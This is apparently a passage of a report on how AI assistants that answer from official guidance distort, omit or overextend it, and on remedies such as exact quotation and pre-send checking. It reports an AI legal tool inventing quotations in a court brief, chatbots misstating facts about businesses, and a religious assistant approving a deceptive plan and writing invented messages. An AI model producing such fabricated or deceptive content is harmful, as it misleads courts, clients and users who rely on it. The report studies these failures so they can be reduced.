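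Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, represented John Farris in his appeal of a sentencing increase for a leading role in drug trafficking. Howe prepared his briefs with CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal research service Westlaw. *United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes what went wrong.

The court became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". It then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also misrepresented two earlier cases. It said the court had reversed a similar sentencing increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It also said the decision in *United States v. Anthony* was based on a lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had admitted to being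 a supervisor.

The invented quotations are overextensions because they add words the sources don't contain. The account of *Washington* is a distortion because it reverses the result. Software that checked only whether the cited authorities existed would have missed all of these errors.

Howe said that a member of his staff had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He admitted that he had not adequately verified it. A lawyer can spend that long improving an argument without opening the cases it depends on.

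The opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel had retrieved the two cases before describing them. If it had, the model misused the right sources; otherwise, it may have filled in the details from its training. The task also differed from answering a question about guidance, because asking a model to argue for one side may make it more likely to overstate what its sources support.

The court removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris, who had not used the tool, had to wait longer for a decision while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

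### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Rivers found that an airline customer did not have to double-check the chatbot. The Sixth Circuit held that a lawyer must verify every citation, even when the tool comes from a trusted provider, and cited the audit of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues in support. These rulings are compatible because Moffatt was a member of the public relying on a company's account of its own policy, while Howe was a professional presenting the law to a court. The Sixth Circuit did not consider whether CoCounsel's maker shared any responsibility.

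In May 2026, two German courts held companies responsible for what their AI systems told users. In the first case, a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot said that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot as part of the clinic's business, not as a third party. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) explains that the court held the clinic responsible even if the chatbot had been trained only on accurate data. The ruling was not yet final when Eckert wrote, and the court had allowed an appeal.

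The text of the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, suggests how the error may have arisen. The clinic's website never described the directors as specialists, but at some point it did advertise that other doctors there held specialist titles. The chatbot may have attributed those titles to the directors. That would be an overextension, which accurate web pages would not have prevented.

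In the second case, a Munich court granted an interim injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court treated the summary as Google's own content, not as a list of other people's pages. Google maintains that its summaries "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*). The court also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly.

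The Munich case is less directly relevant to guidance assistants, because Google's summaries draw on the open web and the false statement was about the publisher, not something the publisher had relied on. The reasoning could still matter to an operator whose assistant rewrites official pages, since the operator would find it hard to argue that the new wording was someone else's.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Businesses must not mislead customers by what the agent says or leaves out, so an omission could break the law even if every sentence in the answer were true. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover.

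Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that a company should be liable for its software's errors as it would be for those of human writers, because excusing them would reward it for replacing the writers. They accept that some AI services may then be too risky to run. Liability would also do harm if operators of guidance assistants responded by refusing questions that the guidance does answer.

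These decisions leave the position of public bodies unclear. The British guidance addresses businesses, and none of the rulings concerns a free government assistant. The courts also did not consider a warning like MyCity's, which users eventually had to accept before asking a question. The Munich court's reasoning suggests that a general warning about AI is a weak defence, but another court might decide differently about a specific and prominent one.

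### How often readers check the sources

Some users in the first GOV.UK Chat pilot discounted the risk of error because of the GOV.UK name. The Government Digital Service also found that some misunderstood how generative AI works, so a warning has to overcome both trust in the institution and mistaken ideas about the technology.

The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three short screens that new users currently see. The first explains what the assistant is for, the second warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources, and the third explains how the service uses their data. Every answer also links to the guidance behind it, but the post gives no figures for how many people follow those links.

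*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 paid participants each asked ten questions and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

Participants checked citations in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 42% checked at least once. "Checking" meant hovering over a citation number to display the web address, so the share who opened and read a page could have been much lower.

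These participants were asking questions for a study, and people may check more often when a tax bill or a medicine is at stake. But even a much higher rate would leave many errors undetected. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong or incomplete answers a day and users check 30% of them, three times the rate in the experiment. Even if every check revealed the error, 700 would go unnoticed. The number would probably be higher for omissions, which are harder to catch by following links.

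### What makes an answer seem trustworthy

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have revealed problems, or people may have checked because they were already suspicious. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on a theory that people monitor others less when they trust them. If that is right, the users who most need to check an official assistant's answers may be the least likely to do so, because the official name has already reassured them.

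A larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), found that adding reference links to AI answers increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them equally, whether the links were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise invalid. The 4,927 participants, representative of American adults, read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control.

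The two studies may disagree about bad citations because the teams made them differently. The random links in the first study came from other people's questions, so a reader who looked at the address might see that it was irrelevant. An invented link can look plausible until someone opens it.

Li and Aral also showed some participants the same information labelled as ordinary search results. People trusted it less when they thought AI had produced it. This suggests that readers are somewhat wary of AI in general, but Li and Aral did not test whether a government or medical society's name would cancel out that wariness.

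Some participants saw coloured highlighting that marked how confident the AI was in each part of its answer, and it lowered their trust whether the marked confidence was high or low. An operator who tries to show uncertainty this way may therefore reduce trust in sound answers as well as doubtful ones. The experiment tested highlighting rather than wording, so it can't establish how readers respond to "reduces pain" compared with "may reduce pain".

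#### How people read general statements

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on wording. It studied generics, which are statements about a whole category that give no quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged generics more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them even higher.

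Models often turn a limited finding into a general statement, as the experiments on rewording found. Suppose the guidance reports that tesmarol reduced pain in one trial of adults, and the assistant writes, "Tesmarol relieves sciatica." A specialist reviewing the answer might fill in the missing limits and consider it acceptable, while a patient might think it applies to everyone with sciatica, including teenagers. Operators who use only experts to review answers could therefore underestimate how much the wording will mislead the public, and using a model as the judge may lead to the same error.

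Peters and colleagues compared how people and models interpreted statements, but did not study what people did afterwards. A patient who overestimates how widely a drug works, for example, may still ask a doctor before taking it.

### Why the rate of harm is unknown

An error becomes a published case only after someone notices it and pursues it. Moffatt had saved a screenshot and was willing to take an airline to a tribunal over C$880. Reporters tested MyCity, and the Sixth Circuit's judges looked up the quotations in Howe's briefs.

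Counts of court cases have the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a database with 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026. About 60% involved people representing themselves. The library notes that the database includes only incidents that someone caught and a court reported. Nobody has counted all the filings prepared with AI, so the 1,058 cases don't give an error rate.

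Some errors are also more likely than others to become published cases. A false quotation is easy to prove once someone checks, and Moffatt could compare the chatbot's reply with the airline's page. But a patient whose assistant omitted a kidney warning might never connect the answer with the illness that followed. Omissions therefore probably make up a larger share of harmful answers than of published cases.

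The reader experiments avoid this selection because the researchers chose who took part and what they saw. But the experiments measured trust, willingness to share and brief checks of sources, and participants did not have to act on the answers, for example by filing a tax return or taking a medicine. An operator could better estimate the rate of harm by asking a random sample of consenting users what they did in the weeks after their questions. Experts could then compare those decisions with the guidance, including decisions by satisfied users who never suspected that anything was missing.

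## Trials of ways to narrow the gap

In the experiments described so far, three measures each reduced errors under some conditions: filtering out irrelevant passages, telling models not to change the certainty of a claim, and telling them to abstain. Operators can go further by making the assistant quote the guidance, rewriting the guidance so it is easier for a model to use, or checking each answer before a user sees it.

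### Quoting instead of paraphrasing

A model can't change a guideline's "consider" to "should" if it doesn't write the answer. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built on this principle for the guidelines of University College London Hospitals. The software numbers each line of a guideline and adds the section heading to it. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picks the right guideline from a list of topics, then replies with only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. The software displays those lines.

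Seven doctors tested the assistant on six guidelines of typical length for the hospital (about 950 words on average). They looked up each answer by hand, put the same question to the assistant and compared the two. None of the assistant's answers contained text from outside the guideline, but 2 of about 55 had a major omission.

A separate test compared the lines the assistant returned with answers that two of the researchers had selected. The assistant found every necessary line (a recall of 100%), but only 43% of the lines it returned were necessary. This test combined the lines from five runs, whereas the doctors saw the result of one run. That may explain why only the doctors found omissions, since a line missed in one run can appear in another.

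The doctors took 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions by hand and 34 seconds with the assistant. The 34 seconds include typing and waiting, but apparently not reading the result. When asked for the dose of one drug, the assistant also returned blood pressure targets and advice on when to add other drugs, so the real saving is probably smaller.

These guidelines were short enough for the model to read in full. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested exact quotation on passages retrieved from more than 100,000 research papers. The best model selected 45% of the relevant words, and 65% of the words it selected were relevant. Another model found 73% of the relevant words, but only 34% of its selection was relevant. The paper calls the method "hallucination-free", which is fair in that every word comes from a source, but a reader could still miss half of what they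 needed. The test had only 20 questions, and the system's developers marked the relevant text themselves.

#### An exact-match check

A model can also write in its own words and attach quotations as evidence. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Airbnb's customer support staff. Claude Opus 4.7 reads a customer's case, searches the company's support articles, and writes step-by-step guidance with up to 15 quotations.

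A short program then looks for each quotation in the article cited for it. The program ignores differences in spacing and between curly and straight quotation marks, but otherwise requires an exact match. If any quotation doesn't match, the program rejects the whole output. This check needs no judge model and always gives the same result on the same text.

All 1,769 quotations in the saved outputs for 132 cases met the standard, because the program enforced it. The team did not log how many earlier attempts the program rejected. The system took about 90 seconds per case, compared with 8 to 9 seconds for the company's existing assistant. The model's reading and writing took up nearly all of the 90 seconds.

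The program does not check guidance the model writes in its own words, so a distorted instruction could appear above an accurate quotation. A busy employee might read only the instruction.

#### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match guarantees only that the quoted words appear in the cited document. If a guideline says, "Do not continue treatment beyond 6 weeks," the quotation "continue treatment beyond 6 weeks" would pass Airbnb's check even though it reverses the rule.

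Quoting whole sentences would prevent that error, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a cited sentence may lack information a reader needs to verify the answer. In the tesmarol recommendation, "Stop treatment after 6 weeks" is a full sentence that mentions neither the drug nor the kidney exception. A quotation from the superseded edition, with its 12-week limit, would also pass if that edition were still in the corpus.

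An assistant can apply even a complete and current quotation to the wrong case. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested AI systems on 140 personal dilemmas. In one, a user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other had said affectionate things about him. Ansari, an assistant for Muslims that searches religious texts, found a genuine text permitting a well-meant untruth to make peace, called the plan "not only permissible; it is highly praised", and wrote the invented messages.

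Kadous and Olsen gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model Ansari runs on, a one-page guide to good counsel but no retrieval. The model refused to invent the messages and wrote truthful ones instead. An exact-match check could not have prevented Ansari's error, because the text was real.

Whether the text covers this plan is a matter of interpretation. Two AI models judged the answers, and religious scholars had not yet reviewed the scenarios. The case shows how retrieval can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. When both systems had the guide, their overall scores were close (0.66 for Ansari and 0.70 for Gemini, on a scale from −1 to 1), and Ansari did better on some questions about specific religious practices.

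### Rewriting the guidance for machines

Guidelines often put doses and drug interactions in tables, which can be hard for a model to read. In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (2024), Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues tested whether a different format would help. They put a European hepatitis C guideline in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, with no search step, and improved the format in stages. The model answered 20 questions, apparently five times each, and experts graded the answers.

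| What the model received | All questions correct | Questions about text | Questions about tables | Patient cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No guideline | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Guideline as published | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Cleaned text, with tables as data files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Consistent structure, with tables as written lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| The same, with a tailored prompt | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

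Turning the tables into lists and giving the text a consistent structure raised accuracy on table questions from 60% to 96%, while accuracy on text questions stayed the same. The format seems to have mattered most where the meaning depended on the original layout. But the team tested each version on the same 20 questions, which its own members had written, so accuracy on new questions would probably be lower than 99%.

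A later study of the same guideline had weaker results on patient cases. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* (Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025) divided the guideline into paragraphs and had GPT-4 Turbo answer from the ten that best matched the question. Experts rated 91.7% of its answers to 15 general questions as accurate. In 25 simulated cases, the model named every treatment the experts had agreed on, with no wrong ones, only 76% of the time. Because the method differed from the earlier one, the drop doesn't show that restructuring failed, but it does show why a perfect score on five cases is weak evidence.

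Both studies used a model that is now old, and newer models may read tables better. Flowcharts are still a concern because Lin and Du's system did poorly on them even after conversion.

#### Keeping exceptions with their rules

An operator can also repeat a rule's conditions wherever the rule appears. The tesmarol time limit could become "Tesmarol for sciatica (adults only, not for people with kidney disease): stop treatment after 6 weeks." A search that found the time limit would then also find the exception.

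The closest test of this idea comes from Airbnb. A model built an index for the support articles, and where several articles each held part of a procedure, it combined the parts on one page. With this index, the quotations contained enough evidence to resolve 110 of the 132 cases. When Bako and colleagues rebuilt the index without combining articles, the number fell to 101. This suggests that combining articles helps, but the difference could be due to chance.

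*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn guidelines into rules that a computer can run. The conversion has several steps, and people can inspect the result of each. In principle, a program with a tesmarol rule could require an answer about kidney disease before it recommended the drug, whereas a model reading the text might omit the question.

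#### Errors in the rewritten version

Rewriting guidance can introduce the same faults as answering questions from it. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, had GPT-4 make 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines easier to read. Three pharmacists reviewed the new versions. According to *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on the study, at least one pharmacist found omissions in 20% of the 153 subsections, changes of meaning in 12% and additions in 5%. Most of the problems (65%) were noticed by only one pharmacist, so a single reviewer would probably have missed many of them.

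The rewriting was for human readers, but an operator who uses a model to restructure guidance for machines takes a similar risk. An error in the rewritten guideline could affect every answer based on it. However, experts can review a rewritten guideline once for each edition, while an assistant produces a new paraphrase for every question. Airbnb limits the danger by using its rewritten pages only for searching and requiring quotations to come from the original articles.

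### Filling gaps in the corpus

Better formatting can't supply a rule that nobody has written down. Airbnb's system produced guidance that a judge accepted in 131 of 132 cases (99.2%), but its quotations were enough to reconstruct the approved guidance in only 110 (83.3%). Bako and colleagues found that in most of the other 22 cases, the system had retrieved the right articles, but the articles lacked a step that experienced staff knew. The paper illustrates this with an invented rule to use email if a file upload fails.

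Improving the search had already helped, since the quotations were sufficient in only 59.8% of cases when the team used the company's existing search service with a simpler process. But no search could find steps that the articles lacked. The team inspected the failures itself and gave no count for each cause, so the exact share due to missing steps is unknown.

In at least 21 cases, the judge accepted guidance that the quotations did not fully support. The model may have taken the unsupported part from the employee's case notes, which it could read, or from its training, which would be overextension. The 99.2% is also hard to interpret. According to the main text, the judge compared the guidance with an approved version, but according to an appendix, it received no such version.

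The obvious remedy is to add the missing steps to the articles, though the team did not test how much this would help. An experienced employee can write the missing step of a company procedure in minutes, but a clinical guideline panel may first have to review the evidence and agree on a recommendation. Until it does, the assistant should decline to answer. Operators can use logs of unanswered questions to decide which gaps to fill first.

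### Checking before sending

The claim checkers described earlier can also run before an answer reaches the user. The operator then has to decide whether to block a flagged answer, repair it or send it to a person. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, estimates that verifying a draft roughly doubles the time needed to generate an answer, because the check can't start until the draft is complete.

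#### A second model

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports an independent test at Leiden University of a trained detector on 2,700 answers in which people had marked any unsupported text. The detector flagged 740 of the 943 flawed answers (78%) and 176 of the 1,757 sound ones (10%).

Blocking every flagged answer would have reduced the share of flawed answers among those sent from 35% to 11%, but it would also have blocked one in ten sound answers. These figures are favourable because the team used the best of its five training runs.

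The team then tried to repair the 916 flagged answers. Another model checked their claims against the source, and software deleted the unsupported ones, replaced them with source text or had a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the software could delete the claim. Three models judged the results, and the table gives figures for two of those models.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged flawed by Llama | Answers still judged flawed by Gemma |
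|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges found that deletion removed the most unsupported content, but they disagreed widely on how much. Before any repair, they also called most of the sound answers flawed, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

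Repair often damaged sound text. Only 40% of the claims the checking model rejected overlapped with text that people had marked as unsupported. The software edited 83.5% of the sound answers the detector had flagged, and deletion left about 75% of their text on average.

Deleting a claim is especially risky for guidance because it can turn a small distortion into a serious omission. If an assistant writes, "Don't take tesmarol if you have weak kidneys," a strict checker might reject the sentence because the guideline says "kidney disease", and the software would then delete the only warning in the answer. Replacing the claim with the guideline's sentence would be safer, provided the software found the right one. In one of the study's examples, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about the menu.

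#### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can check some facts without a second model. *VerityGate* (2026) applies four rules to each claim. The cited evidence must exist and be of the right type for the claim, and any names and any numbers must be on a list of permitted ones. The model gets one chance to correct claims that fail, and the user receives only the claims that pass.

Across 150 test cases per model, one correction reduced the highest count of numerical errors for any model from 388 to 97. It did much less to reduce claims with the wrong type of evidence, and every model still made between 652 and 841 of them. These counts don't measure how many of the rejected claims were true.

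*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested rules that check answers drawn from company databases. The rules rejected none of 140 correct queries, so their false alarm rate was probably below about 2%. But 14 of the 86 answers the rules passed in one test were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 they passed in another.

Rules for guidance would probably have the same weakness. A check on numbers would catch "Take tesmarol for 10 weeks" if no tesmarol page mentioned 10 weeks. It would pass "Take tesmarol for at least 6 weeks" because the number is right, even though the words around it are wrong.

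#### Human approval

Citizens Advice, a British network of charities, uses an assistant called Caddy to help its advisers with questions about subjects such as debt and benefits. SCVO's *Building Caddy, an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025) describes how Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources and a supervisor reviews it before the adviser sees it. The adviser then speaks to the client.

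A randomised trial found that Caddy halved the time advisers took to respond and doubled their confidence in their answers, according to *Frontline services*, a British government page. These are the operator's figures, and faster, more confident answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

Supervisors also became a bottleneck. Stanford Law School reports that some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. According to the current government page, Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed". This saves supervisors time, but the service depends on a reliable way to identify which answers need checking.

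*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they sent, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Replies to patients may need more personal detail than answers about benefits rules, which could explain part of the difference from Caddy.

A draft can also influence the person checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reading a mammogram differs from comparing an answer with a guideline, where the reviewer can look up the rule. Even so, an operator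 could ask reviewers to read the relevant guidance before the draft, so the draft doesn't shape what they expect to find.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The remedies address different faults, and some can make another fault worse.

| Remedy | Distortion | Omission | Overextension | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | Preserves the wording, but a misleading cut can change the meaning | Can cause it if the quotation is too short | Stops invented text, but not use in the wrong case | Answers that are longer or less direct |
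| Restructured guidance | Makes tables harder to misread | Helps if each rule includes its exceptions | Helps if each rule names the people it covers | Expert review of every edition |
| New content for gaps | Little effect | Supplies missing steps | Gives the model less reason to guess | Expert time to agree on the content |
| Second model | Catches some | Misses most without a list of required items | Catches some | Delay, and damage to sound answers |
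| Fixed rules | Catch wrong names and numbers | Catch only warnings the operator has listed | Catch names and numbers from outside the source | Writing and updating the rules |
| Human approval | Depends on the reviewer | Works better with the guidance and a list of warnings | Depends on the reviewer | Staff time and delay |

Omissions are the hardest fault to catch with these remedies. For a few critical warnings, an operator could use a fixed rule to add the guideline's exact words whenever an answer recommends the drug they apply to. Every answer that recommended tesmarol would then include the kidney exception. Readers may start to ignore warnings that appear too often, so the list of such warnings should be short.

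The check for required warnings should run last, on the exact text the user will see. If software adds the kidney warning before a second model deletes unsupported claims, that model might remove the warning by mistake.
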